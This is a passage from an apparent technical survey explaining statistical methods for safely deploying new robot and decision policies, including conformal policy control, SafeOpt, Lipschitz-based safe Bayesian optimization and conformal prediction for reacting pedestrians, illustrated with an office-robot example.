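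(2.6 × 5 + 0.91 × 4.75 + 2.6 × 1) / 1,002.6 ≈ 2%

The weight of 2.6 is higher than β because dividing by ψ(β), here 0.58, raises all the probabilities again. So β = 1.5 does not mean "at most 1.5 times as often."

The worst-case term matters less as the log grows. The table assumes that each log contains exactly the expected number of losses.

| Logged passes | β | Robot drives through on | True risk |
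|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.54 | 5.2% of passes | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 13% of passes | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 15% of passes | 2.0% |
| 1,000, without worst-case term | 1.9 | 16% of passes | 2.0% |

In the last row, the risk is exactly 2% only because the log is typical. Real logs vary, and a log with few harmful drive-throughs leads the owner to choose a bolder policy. Suppose the log has 50 drive-throughs, each with a 10% chance of harm, and everything else is at its average. Averaged over all such logs, the chosen policy's true risk is about 2.4% without the worst-case term and just under 2% with it. The excess over 2% without the term comes from the optimizer's curse.

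The robot also needs a way to draw actions from the clipped policy. Adding up ψ(β) is easy for two actions but impossible for, say, all possible protein sequences. Prinster and colleagues use *rejection sampling*, which doesn't need ψ(β) at this stage. The candidate proposes an action, and the computer accepts it with probability

min[1, β × π_old(a | x) / π_new(a | x)]

If the computer rejects the action, the candidate proposes another. At the corner, the computer accepts every proposal to stop and 15% of proposals to drive through, so the robot drives through on 13% of passes. This takes about 1.7 proposals per pass, all before the robot moves. When β is small, it is usually more efficient to let the old policy propose the actions and apply a different acceptance rule.

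The owner can change α later without retraining either policy. To compute the weights, the algorithm needs sums that depend on β, but it can estimate them from actions the candidate policy proposes, without executing those actions.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem states that the deployed policy's expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε measures instability. It is the average relative change in the chosen β when one case in the data is replaced by another. If such a replacement changes β by 1% on average, the bound at the corner is 2% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 3%. If it changes β by 5%, the bound is 6.9%, which is useless because the candidate's own risk is only 5.25%. The bound is a worst case, however, and in the calculation above the average risk stayed just below 2%.

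The proof compares the owner with an imaginary one who knows how the next case will turn out. The imaginary owner chooses the largest β for which the weighted average loss, including the next case, is at most α. The real owner assumes the next case will turn out as badly as possible, so never chooses a larger β than the imaginary owner. But the real owner's choice also depends on which case comes last, and the ε term accounts for this.

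Clipping helps here because it guarantees that the policy changes smoothly with β. Prinster and colleagues prove that changing β by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%. In their general version of conformal risk control, the loss has to change smoothly with the setting, which the user often can't verify. A user who knows how smoothly the loss changes can run the general version with a slightly stricter tolerance and keep the expected loss at or below α, with no extra term. Prinster and colleagues say that an analogous result would hold for policy control.

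The theorem also requires that the old policy's expected loss be at most α and that no loss exceed B. The old policy must pass the algorithm's own check, which the owner can verify from the log. Each policy must also give a positive probability to every action that the others might take.

Suppose the office robot decides once per trip, the log of its clean year contains 10,000 trips without a collision, and α is 0.03%. All the logged losses are zero, so only the worst-case term is left, and it stays within α as long as w_max is no more than about 3. The owner could make some kinds of trips up to three times as common as before. Multiplying the old policy's 95% confidence limit by 3, as in the previous section, would give a limit of 0.09%. Conformal policy control allows the same ratio with α at 0.03% because it controls the average over possible logs and doesn't give 95% confidence about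 the log the owner has. The clean year gives only 95% confidence that the old policy's own risk meets the method's condition.

### Tests in simulation

Prinster and colleagues tested conformal policy control on *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses which data to label next. The datasets covered a robot arm's movements, the noise from aircraft wing sections, and people's use of medical care. The algorithm started in a region of typical records and favored records for which its predictions were uncertain. This pushed it toward violations, because the researchers had marked unusual records as likely to be infeasible.

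With α = 0.2, conformal policy control kept the violation rate at the target while the learner's prediction error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without control. The constraint was artificial, and violating it did little harm because infeasible records only had noisier labels.

The second test resembled protein design. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a test function scored them by how well they matched hidden patterns. Certain pairs of neighboring symbols made a sequence infeasible. The researchers first trained the model to imitate improvements found by a simpler search method. The resulting model served as the safe policy. They then trained it on its own results for up to 20 more rounds. They chose a training method that tends to produce many infeasible sequences.

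The share of infeasible proposals quickly rose to more than 80% without control. With control, it followed the chosen α, and the sequences still improved. Moderate control, with α above 0.6, gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences. A tolerance of 0.6 lets more than half of the proposals fail, which may be acceptable when a failure wastes one test but not when it injures someone.

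Another test compared a standard algorithm for optimization under unknown constraints with and without conformal policy control. The safe policy started in a feasible area away from the best solution, and the allowed violation rate, α, was 0.4. The standard algorithm alone exceeded this rate at all three settings tested. Adding conformal policy control brought the rate well below 0.4, with similar or better rewards.

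The paper also reports an experiment on medical questions, in which the method filtered answers a language model had already written instead of regulating a policy. It removed claims in which the model had low confidence, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. This share can rise as the filter gets stricter. For example, if an answer has one true claim with low confidence and one false claim with high confidence, removing the true claim raises the share from 50% to 100%. For targets from 0.5% to 10%, the general version of conformal risk control kept the average share at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

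The policy tests used tolerances of 20% and 40%, more than 600 times the 0.03% that the office robot's owner wants. No test involved a physical machine. The results show that the method can regulate a policy without ruining its performance, but they provide little evidence about rare accidents.

### Where the guarantee can mislead

The guarantee holds on average over the logs that the owner might have collected. In the corner example with 1,000 passes, about a quarter of logs have three or fewer harmful drive-throughs, and the chosen policy's true risk is then at least 2.4%. About 3% of logs have at most one, and the risk is then above 4.5%. An owner can't tell that they have such a log. *Seldonian algorithms*, an older family of methods, offer a stricter guarantee that the deployed policy meets its constraints with a stated high probability. They are more conservative and return a policy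 only if the evidence is sufficient. Prinster and colleagues note that these algorithms can certify their own solutions but can't regulate a policy that someone else has trained.

The guarantee is also an average over situations, like the guarantees in the previous section. Prinster and colleagues consider it natural for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular situation.

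The mix of situations also has to stay the same. If the corridor gets busier because the company hires more people, the owner needs to recalibrate β. The robot's own actions can also change which situations it meets next, as at the wall markers. Treating the whole trip as one decision would account for this, but the ratios multiply, so a small β would leave little room for change.

The algorithm needs the exact probability of each action under both policies, which many language models can calculate. If engineers have to estimate the ratio of these probabilities, errors in the estimate can break the guarantee, as with the methods in the previous section.

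Even when the probabilities were exact, the experiments did not use the weights the theorem requires. After the first round, the log contains actions from several policies, and the exact weights again involve all possible orderings. The algorithm instead treats each old case as a random draw from a mixture of the past policies. It also estimates w_max as the largest weight in a sample of proposed actions, so it can miss a rare action with a larger weight. The theorem doesn't cover the errors from these approximations.

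None of this helps the owner reach 3 m/s. The old policy never drives at that speed, so β × π_old is zero there for every β. If the candidate always drives at 3 m/s, clipping removes all of its actions. Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing a small share of the old policy into the candidate to satisfy the condition on positive probabilities. The algorithm would then run, but it would return the old policy.

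### Stopping only where it helps

At the blind corner, conformal policy control makes the robot drive through on a random 13% of passes. It would be better to drive through when nobody is likely to be there. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing policy that its users want to keep and changes as few of that policy's decisions as possible, switching to a safer fallback where this reduces the estimated risk the most.

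Suppose the owner wants the robot always to drive through, with stopping as the fallback. A model gives each pass a score, which is the estimated drop in risk if the robot stops. The robot stops whenever the score reaches a threshold. To set it, the algorithm calculates for each possible threshold

(number of logged passes that would have ended in harm + 1) / (n + 1)

and picks the highest threshold for which the result is at most the tolerance. With 999 logged passes and a tolerance of 2%, the threshold may allow at most 19 harmful passes. The added 1 has the same function as the worst-case term in conformal policy control.

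This method requires the owner to work out what each of the two actions would have led to on every logged pass. It uses no likelihood ratios, and the logged policy doesn't have to choose at random. The log of the robot's own actions would not be enough, but a ceiling camera that records whether anyone was coming might make this possible, provided that people walk the same way whatever the robot does.

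If the fallback can never cause harm, the expected risk is at most the tolerance, assuming only that the cases are exchangeable. The number of harmful passes can't fall as the threshold rises, because raising it replaces safe actions with possibly harmful ones. Stopping at the corner isn't perfectly safe, since 0.5% of stops also end with someone jumping aside. For imperfect fallbacks, Joshi and colleagues prove that the risk exceeds the tolerance by at most a constant times log(n + 1)/(n + 1) once n is large enough. With n = 1,000 passes, that fraction is 0.7 percentage points, and the constant depends on the data. The proof also requires the score to be informative, so that stopping when the score is high helps on average.

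The researchers tested the method on diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays, on deciding when a language model should use a slower thinking mode, and on a synthetic task. The method met or nearly met the tolerances and left more of the original decisions unchanged than switching at random did.

### Limiting harm compared with doing nothing

Conformal policy control counts all harm, including harm that the old policy would also have caused. Jin and Egami's method from the previous section counts only people whom the treatment leaves worse off. If 1,000 people go through the system and α is 2%, the expected number left worse off is at most 20.

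For each person, the method starts by assuming that the treatment would cause harm, then tests that assumption statistically. It compares the person with earlier cases, selecting the records that more sharply indicate possible harm, and calculates a *p-value*, which is small when the assumption of harm fits the data poorly. The method gives the treatment if the p-value is at most α and withholds it otherwise.

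The limit applies to the probability that a person is both treated and harmed, not to the share of treated people who are harmed. Jin and Egami note that a policy could meet the limit by treating a random 2% of people, even if the treatment harmed every one of them. Their method is more useful because it looks for people who are unlikely to be harmed. If its outcome models converge to the truth, it also approaches the best average result that any policy within the limit can guarantee from such records.

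The method applies to a choice between two options when the outcome is either good or bad. The blind corner fits if driving through is the treatment. The records must include both options, and everyone in them must have had some chance of receiving either one.

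## Enlarging the safe set through cautious trials

The owner can't use conformal policy control to approve speeds that the old policy never used, so the owner has to learn about them by trying them. Even the first faster trial has to be safe, and the owner must choose its speed before seeing the result.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for this problem. It adjusts a setting, such as a top speed or the strength of a medical treatment, over a series of trials. Each trial gives a score with some measurement error, and the true score must never drop below a fixed limit.

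Suppose the owner tests the robot at night by driving it straight at the closed glass door. The sensors detect the glass from 4 meters away, and the robot brakes as hard as it can. The setting is the speed v, the score is the distance left to the door when the robot stops, and the limit is half a meter. With the old brakes, the robot stops 4 − v²/2 meters from the door, but the owner doesn't know this formula and has only the measurements.

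### From one safe setting to the next

SafeOpt starts from a *seed*, a set of settings already known to be safe. A record of cautious behavior is a good source of seeds. Here the seed is 1 m/s, which leaves 3.5 meters.

After each trial, the algorithm updates a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which similar settings tend to have similar scores. For every setting x, tried or untried, the process gives a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near past trials and larger further away. SafeOpt turns these into two bounds:

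lower bound = μ(x) − βσ(x)

upper bound = μ(x) + βσ(x)

The scaling factor β determines how wide the bounds are. If a later trial would widen them at some setting, the algorithm keeps the narrower ones.

To add new settings, SafeOpt uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, a ceiling on how much the score can change per unit of the setting. It adds an untried setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x that is already in the set satisfies

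lower bound at x − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ limit

Sui and colleagues also describe a less conservative variant that adds a setting as soon as its own lower bound is above the limit. This makes the algorithm less sensitive to the choice of L, and they note that in practice one can drop L. Safety then depends entirely on the Gaussian process.

The algorithm next chooses a trial from the safe set. Some safe settings are potential *expanders*, whose upper bound is high enough that a good result could add a new setting to the set. Others are potential *maximizers*, whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound, so they might have the highest score. SafeOpt tries the expander or maximizer with the widest gap between its bounds. Sui and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that picks the safe setting with the highest upper bound. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck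 because it neglected low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set, which are the ones that enlarge it.

The original version uses a single score to measure both performance and safety. The robot's owner needs one score for parcels per hour and another for the distance to the door. Later versions allow this by modeling each constraint as its own function.

If the assumptions hold, SafeOpt keeps every trial above the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. It also finds a setting close to the best one it can reach safely, which may not be the best overall. If the robot's load wobbles dangerously between 1.6 and 1.8 m/s but is stable at 2 m/s, SafeOpt may never be able to justify a step across the gap, and would then stay below 1.6 m/s.

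Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on artificial functions, movie ratings, and recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, where each setting was an arrangement of stimulating electrodes. An ordinary optimization algorithm soon tried settings below the safety limit, while SafeOpt very rarely did. However, the researchers had fitted the spinal model's smoothness to 351 recorded stimulations in 126 electrode arrangements, data that someone starting with a single safe setting would not have.

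### When the assumed rate is too low

Suppose a trial's score clears the limit by 0.6 meters. If the score changes by at most 2 meters for each m/s of speed, all speeds within 0.6/2 = 0.3 m/s of the trial's speed are safe. If it can actually change by 3 meters for each m/s, it can fall by 0.9 meters over 0.3 m/s, so a speed at the edge of the supposedly safe region can score 0.3 meters below the limit.

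The cautious log makes this kind of mistake likely. In the glass-door test, the score falls at a rate equal to the speed, so the rate is 1 at 1 m/s and 3 at 3 m/s. The owner's data stop at 1 m/s, so the steepest rate they contain is 1. The table shows what happens under three assumptions if the owner always tries the fastest speed the rule permits, up to 3 m/s. For simplicity, it leaves out measurement errors.

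| Assumed maximum rate | Second trial | Third trial | Fourth trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 m/s, stops at 2 m | 2.5 m/s, stops at 0.88 m | 2.63 m/s, stops at 0.55 m |
| 2 | 2.5 m/s, stops at 0.88 m | 2.69 m/s, stops at 0.39 m | none, limit broken |
| 1 | 3 m/s, hits the door at 1 m/s | none | none |

With the correct rate, the steps shrink as the robot approaches 2.65 m/s, the highest speed that satisfies the limit. The owner learns that 3 m/s is too fast for this door without running the robot at that speed.

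In the second row, the first two trials give no sign that the assumption is wrong. Between 1 and 2.5 m/s, the score falls by an average of 1.75 meters per m/s, which is below the assumed maximum of 2. The first trial to contradict the assumption also breaks the limit.

### The norm behind the bounds

SafeOpt can add unsafe settings even when its Lipschitz constant is correct, because its rule for adding settings starts from the Gaussian process's lower bound. This can happen if the true score is below that bound.

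The proof that the bounds hold depends on the *kernel*, the formula that determines how strongly the process relates the scores of two settings. Each kernel defines a family of functions called a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), whose members are sums of smooth bumps. The *RKHS norm* is a number that measures how large and how uneven such a function is. With a standard kernel, a single bump of height 5 has a norm of 5. A function with sudden drops needs tall bumps that partly cancel each other out, so its norm is larger. The scaling factor that guarantees the bounds has the form

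β = RKHS norm of the true score + allowance for measurement noise

For a function with a norm of 10, β must therefore be at least 10. Programmers have usually fixed it at 2, 3 or 4 because the older theoretical values gave bounds too wide to be useful. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) notes that most algorithms still fix β, which leaves their guarantees with little practical meaning.

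Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this shortcut in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They generated 100 functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 trials per run. They computed a valid Lipschitz constant from each function, so any violation had to come from the Gaussian process's bounds. The last column of the table shows how far the final recommended setting was above the limit, as a share of the best possible margin.

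| Version | Runs that did not start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Lipschitz-only algorithm | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

SafeOpt broke the limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function with the customary factor of 2, but never with the true norm. When the researchers set the norm to a quarter of its true value, 1,338 runs on the worst function were unsafe, although the permitted failure probability was 1%.

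Too high a norm causes the opposite failure. At twice the true value, the bounds were so wide that two-thirds of the runs could not start, and even at the correct value 30% could not. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a guess of five times the true norm keeps the algorithm from sampling any setting. An owner who is unsure of the norm therefore has little room to guess high for safety.

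Other inputs matter besides the norm. Fiedler and colleagues also tested SafeOpt with the true norm but a model that assumed scores stay similar over four times the true distance, and it broke the limit.

The fixed factor has some practical support. On average, 96% of the runs with β = 2 were safe, and several research groups have used such versions successfully on real robots. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, says that these shortcuts often invalidate the guarantees but may still produce useful "cautious" behavior. This may be enough when a failure only ends an experiment early, but not when an owner relies on the stated probability of failure.

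### Why the safe data do not reveal the norm

Mathematicians have several exact formulas for the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues found none that converts ordinary engineering knowledge, such as a robot's mass or braking force, into a usable upper bound.

Measurements alone give a lower bound on the norm of the unknown function, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain that the standard curve through a set of measured points has the smallest norm of all the functions that fit them. The true norm is therefore at least as large, and it could be much larger. For example, a gentle curve fits the robot's stops at up to 1 m/s, but so does a function that follows the same curve and then plunges at 1.2 m/s.

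Wenzel and colleagues propose an estimator that tracks how the curve's norm grows as the measured points get denser, and extrapolates from the trend. It requires a sufficiently smooth function and noise-free measurements that are safe to take. An engineer can meet these conditions when approximating a controller that already exists as a slow computer program, since running the program harms nobody. The robot's owner can't assume that every speed is safe to measure, because the trials are meant to establish that. Wenzel and colleagues say no general solution exists yet.

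### Relying on the Lipschitz constant alone

Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), removes the Gaussian process from the safety rule. It adds an untried setting x′ after a trial at x if

measured score at x − E − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ limit

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes two steps. The true score at x is at least the measured score minus E, and the score at x′ can be lower than that by at most L times the distance. If L and E are correct, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

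LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose among the safe settings. A poor model can waste trials but can't make them unsafe, so the user can set β to 2. In the experiment above, the algorithm had no unsafe runs, almost always started, and found better settings than SafeOpt did with the true norm. Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that it explores everything it safely could, and they suspect it does not on some unusual functions.

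The Lipschitz constant L in these tests came from evaluating the true function on a fine grid and adding 10%. An owner can't do this without trying every speed. Estimating L from a few trials doesn't work either because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, those trials would already have to be safe. A later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation.

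For the office robot, the maximum rate of change from physics is v/a, the top speed divided by the braking rate. With the old brakes at 3 m/s, this is 3. A wet floor that halves the braking rate raises it to 6, so an owner who assumed 3 could again take steps that are too long. The advantage over the RKHS norm is that an engineer can discuss a rate in meters per m/s, check it against the brake manufacturer's data and see what would make it wrong.

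The error bound E must also cover the largest possible error. Suppose a sensor is usually accurate to 2 centimeters but occasionally misses the glass and measures the distance to the wall behind it. If E is set to 2 centimeters, the proof doesn't cover a trial with such a reading.

LoSBO compares settings on a grid, which becomes impractical with more than a few dimensions. Fiedler and colleagues also developed a grid-free version and tested it on simulated problems with up to ten dimensions. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, engineers have applied the Lipschitz approach to steering controllers in cars, but finding a valid L in practice is "not trivial".

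### Estimating the norm during the trials

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm and tries to estimate it as the trials proceed, using a neural network. To check the estimate, the algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and vary freely elsewhere. It can calculate the norm of each because it built the function. It then compares the estimate with the average of these norms plus a statistical margin. If the estimate is still too low after a set number of random functions, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor.

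In one example with a true norm of 1, the estimate had to reach 5.7 after 5 measurements, 3.0 after 20 and 1.7 after 50. The algorithm is therefore cautious at first and becomes less so as data accumulate. The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average over infinitely many such random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially when a very uneven function has few measurements. One such case is a log of cautious behavior from a system with a sudden drop beyond the explored range.

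The 2025 version by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues uses 1,000 random functions. It discards a limited number of the highest norms and generally uses the next highest as the bound. The proof now assumes that the true function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the others. The estimate was too low for two of the 200 artificial functions the researchers tested it on. These were random sums of bumps, like the original 1,000, which favors the method.

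This version also estimates separate norms for small regions around each trial. The algorithm can then take larger steps where the score changes gently, even if the score changes sharply elsewhere.

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained policies for six simulated systems, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot. They then changed the simulations, for example by adding wind, and let the algorithms tune a correction to each policy's actions. The new algorithm improved the reward in all six systems without breaking the safety limit. SafeOpt often broke the limit when its assumed norm was small, sometimes by crashing the lander, and mostly stalled or explored very slowly when the norm was large.

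The guarantee is modest, giving about an 89% probability of a fully safe run with the parameters used in the experiments, and it holds with 99% confidence. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness. In reality there is one fixed function, nobody can sample from the distribution that produced it, and choosing a distribution amounts to a prior belief about the function.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) requires neither the norm nor the Lipschitz constant. It draws random functions that fit the data and uses their highest and lowest values at each setting as the bounds. The user can include functions with sudden jumps, which the other methods handle badly. But the guarantee still requires the true function to come from the same distribution as the random ones, so the bounds can miss a jump in the real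 system if the user didn't include jumps.

The researchers tested all three methods on a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm keeps upright. The runs lasted about 15, 30 and 20 trials, and none broke the limit. Even if we pool the runs, about 65 trials without a violation only show that the violation rate is below about 5%.

### What each trial adds

A single trial at 2 m/s gives the owner new evidence about that speed, which methods that reuse the old log do not. The owner can then base the next decision on an observed result instead of an assumption. In the first row of the glass-door table, three faster trials more than doubled the proven speed.

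This efficiency depends on having a score that shows how close each trial came to failure. A stop 88 centimeters from the door is informative even though nothing went wrong. If the owner can only count collisions and wants to show that they happen on fewer than 3 in 10,000 trips, the owner needs 10,000 clean trips at every new speed. SafeOpt's limit applies to a setting's expected score, so an individual trial at a safe setting can still go badly. A score from an empty corridor also doesn't account for people, who may behave differently around a faster robot.

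The size of each step still depends on an assumption about states the agent has not visited. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Its own method assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm.

Evidence from the safe region can be particularly misleading about this assumption. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues expect functions to be roughest in unsafe areas. Their example is a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a fixed number at each step. With a multiplier of 0.9999 the system slowly settles, but with 1.0001 it drifts away, and after 100,000 steps its distance has grown about 22,000-fold. Trials with multipliers well below 1 would show a smooth, gentle function and little sign of this change.

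The owner can reduce the damage from a wrong assumption by taking smaller steps than the rule allows. At speeds near 2.65 m/s, raising the robot's speed by only 0.05 m/s per trial moves the stopping point about 13 centimeters closer to the door each time. In the first trial to break the half-meter limit, the robot would still stop well short of the glass, and the owner would already have seen the stopping point shift by more with each trial. This protection works only if the danger increases gradually. If the wheels lose their grip at 2.2 m/s, the trial at 2.15 m/s could look normal and the robot could hit the door in the next one.

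## Allowing for people and machines that react to the new policy

Braking tests in an empty corridor and the log of a slow robot can't show what people will do when the robot comes toward them at 3 m/s.

Reweighting the log assumes that each action still has the same outcomes, which may not hold if people react to the new policy. The old robot usually stopped at the blind corner, so people who use the corridor every day may have learned to walk out without looking. If the candidate policy drives through half the time, they may start to look, and the share of drive-throughs that make someone jump aside could fall from 10% to 4%. Or they could misjudge a robot that no longer behaves as they expect, and the share could rise to 20%. The candidate's true risk would be 2.25% in the first case and 10.25% in the second, but the reweighted estimate would be 5.25% in both.

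Reweighting can handle reactions within a trip, such as a person stepping back from an accelerating robot, but only if the old robot sometimes accelerated like that near people.

### Planning around a pedestrian who reacts

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a self-driving car that has to pass a pedestrian. A simple model predicts where the pedestrian will be at each moment, and the car stays at least a distance r plus a fixed safety distance from each predicted position. Conformal prediction can set r from the errors in past runs. The error of a run is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions, and r has to be at least as large as the error in, say, 90% of runs.

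This works if the pedestrian ignores the car. If the pedestrian reacts, the calculation becomes circular. A smaller radius lets the car take a more direct path, the new path changes where the pedestrian walks, and that changes the radius the car needs.

The researchers avoid this circularity by working in rounds. They start with a radius wide enough to make the first plan safe, run that plan many times and record the pedestrians' paths. From these they calculate q, the radius that would have been sufficient. They then add a margin for the effect of changing the plan, compute a new plan with the resulting radius, and repeat. To calculate the margin, they treat the change of plan as the adversary in *adversarially robust conformal prediction*, a technique designed for inputs that an adversary can alter by a limited amount.

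The size of the margin depends on two sensitivities. One, β, is the furthest a pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the car's controls. The other is the most the controls can change for each meter of change in the radius. Their product, κ, measures the strength of the reaction in meters of pedestrian movement per meter of radius. The new radius has to satisfy

r(new) = q + κ × |r(new) − r|

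where r is the current radius. The new radius appears on both sides because a larger step requires a larger margin. If q is smaller than r, the solution is

r(new) = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

Suppose r is 2 meters, q is 1 meter and κ is 0.25. Cutting the radius to 1 meter would change it by 1 meter, so pedestrians could shift by another 0.25 meters and leave the circle. The formula gives a radius of 1.2 meters instead. This changes the radius by 0.8 meters, which can shift pedestrians by 0.2 meters, so the new radius equals q plus that shift. If the next round also measures q = 1, the radius falls to 1.04 meters.

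If pedestrians stray further than the current radius, it has to grow:

r(new) = (q − κr) / (1 − κ)

With r = 1.2 and q = 1.5, the next radius is 1.6 meters.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also describe a slower version that tries different radii, computes the plan for each, and uses the actual change in the controls to set the margin. With either version, before anyone runs the new plan in each round, the owner can be 95% confident that at least 90% of pedestrians will stay within the new radius. The confidence applies to each round separately, so over 20 rounds the owner should allow for about one that misses the target.

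### A car and five quadcopters

In the first simulation, a pedestrian moved away from the car, moving faster the closer the car came. The researchers deliberately left this reaction out of the model that predicted the pedestrian's path. They ran each plan 1,000 times before updating it.

With the added margin, the radius shrank from its wide starting value and settled near 0.78. The car's plans became more efficient, and coverage of the pedestrian's path stayed at the 90% target throughout. Two other rules relied on a single early measurement and kept the radius near 0.54. Their plans were even more efficient, but their circles contained almost none of the pedestrians' full paths. Another rule measured q again after every round but added no margin. Its coverage also fell almost to zero in the early rounds, then recovered once the radius settled.

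Coverage collapsed so completely because the simulated pedestrians all reacted in the same way. Random variation moved each of them by only about 0.1 in each direction over a run, so a radius that was 0.24 too small missed nearly all of them. Real pedestrians differ more, so coverage would probably fall more gradually. Pedestrians can also leave the circle without being hit, and these left it mainly by moving away from the car.

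In the second simulation, a quadcopter flew toward a goal among five others that reacted to it. The researchers started with a radius of 8 meters and set κ to 0.6. The first measurement gave a q of about 1.31 meters, so the next radius was

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 meters

By the fifth update, the radius had shrunk to about 1 meter. The quadcopter's reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, while coverage of the other aircraft's paths stayed above 90%. Its reward was lower under rules that kept the radius at 1.31 meters.

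None of the rules led to a collision, not even the one without a margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters' training, which penalized collisions and took place among aircraft that were also avoiding them. Changing one quadcopter's plan therefore had little effect on the others. The experiment shows that the method can remove unnecessary caution, but it does not test whether the margin prevents accidents.

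### How strongly people react

The formula for a growing radius works only if κ is below 1. Otherwise, each meter added to the radius could make pedestrians stray by another meter or more, and the radius would never be large enough.

The proof that the radius settles at a stable value requires κ to be below 1/3. Apart from measurement error, each round multiplies the radius's distance from that value by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). This bound is about 0.67 when κ is 0.25, so the distance shrinks, but the bound is 3 for the quadcopters, whose κ is 0.6. Their radius settled anyway, perhaps because it was shrinking. In rounds when the radius shrinks, the bound is 2κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.75 for the quadcopters.

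An owner who underestimates κ loses the protection. If the true value in the earlier example is 0.6 instead of 0.25, cutting the radius from 2 to 1.2 meters could lead people to stray by up to 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.48 meters.

In principle, the owner could derive β from limits on how sharply each agent's movement responds to the other's, and then derive κ from β. But the resulting bound grows exponentially with the length of the plan and soon becomes too large to be useful. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest instead estimating the sensitivities from data by computing plans for a range of radii, recording how the pedestrians move under each plan, and using the steepest change between any two.

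Computing the plans is harmless, but recording people's reactions requires running plans with small radii near them before anyone knows that those plans are safe. If the owner tests only wide radii, people may react mildly in every test and strongly once the robot comes closer. The glass-door test had the same problem, since slow trials gave too gentle a slope. A simulator avoids the danger, but the estimate then describes simulated people. The definition of κ also compares the same person, with the same intentions, under two plans, and this can be done exactly in a simulator but not in a real corridor.

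The theory assumes that reactions change gradually with the robot's behavior. But someone waiting to cross the corridor may go first if the robot is slightly slower and wait if it is slightly faster. A tiny change in speed then moves that person's path by meters, and no useful κ exists. The theory also assumes that people keep reacting by the same rule. It can allow for people who step back from a fast robot, but not for people who learn over several months that the robot always gives way.

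For a candidate policy that doesn't come from the same planner, the owner can calculate the margin from β and the change in the controls. Suppose each additional 1 m/s can shift a person's path by half a meter. Raising the speed from 1 to 3 m/s would then require an extra meter of clearance around each person, which many corridors don't have room for. Raising it to 1.2 m/s would require only 10 extra centimeters. As with SafeOpt, small steps from a safe starting point are easier to justify, provided the assumed rate of change is right.

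### Teams of robots

Robots that work together also react to each other. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams that mix classes of robots, such as ground vehicles and drones. Each class has its own margin and κ.

Errors within a team are not independent, because one robot's mistake affects the others. The method therefore gives each class one score per mission and treats each mission, rather than each robot, as a data point. The user decides how many robots may exceed their error bound. If one of five may exceed it, the mission's score is the fourth-smallest of the five errors. If no permitted margins satisfy the safety condition, the team returns to its cautious initial margins.

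The researchers tested the method in three simulations with a coverage target of 90%. In the first, six drones of two classes shared a load, and the margins covered the errors in 99.9% of missions for one class and 96.1% for the other. Coverage also stayed above 90% in the other two simulations, one of keeping a formation around obstacles and one of tracking a moving target. Without the κ term, coverage fell below 90% in the formation task and did not consistently reach 90% in the tracking task. Fewer robots in the formation task also avoided collisions after the first update.

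Cherenson and Panagou derived κ from the equations of motion only for the drones with the load, obtaining 0.106 and 0.324. In the other two tasks they set values between 1.6 and 11.6 without giving a derivation. Such high values slow progress. With a κ of 10, a margin can close less than a tenth of the gap to its measured value in each round. The margin also can't grow, so the team has to return to its initial margins after a single measurement above the current one.

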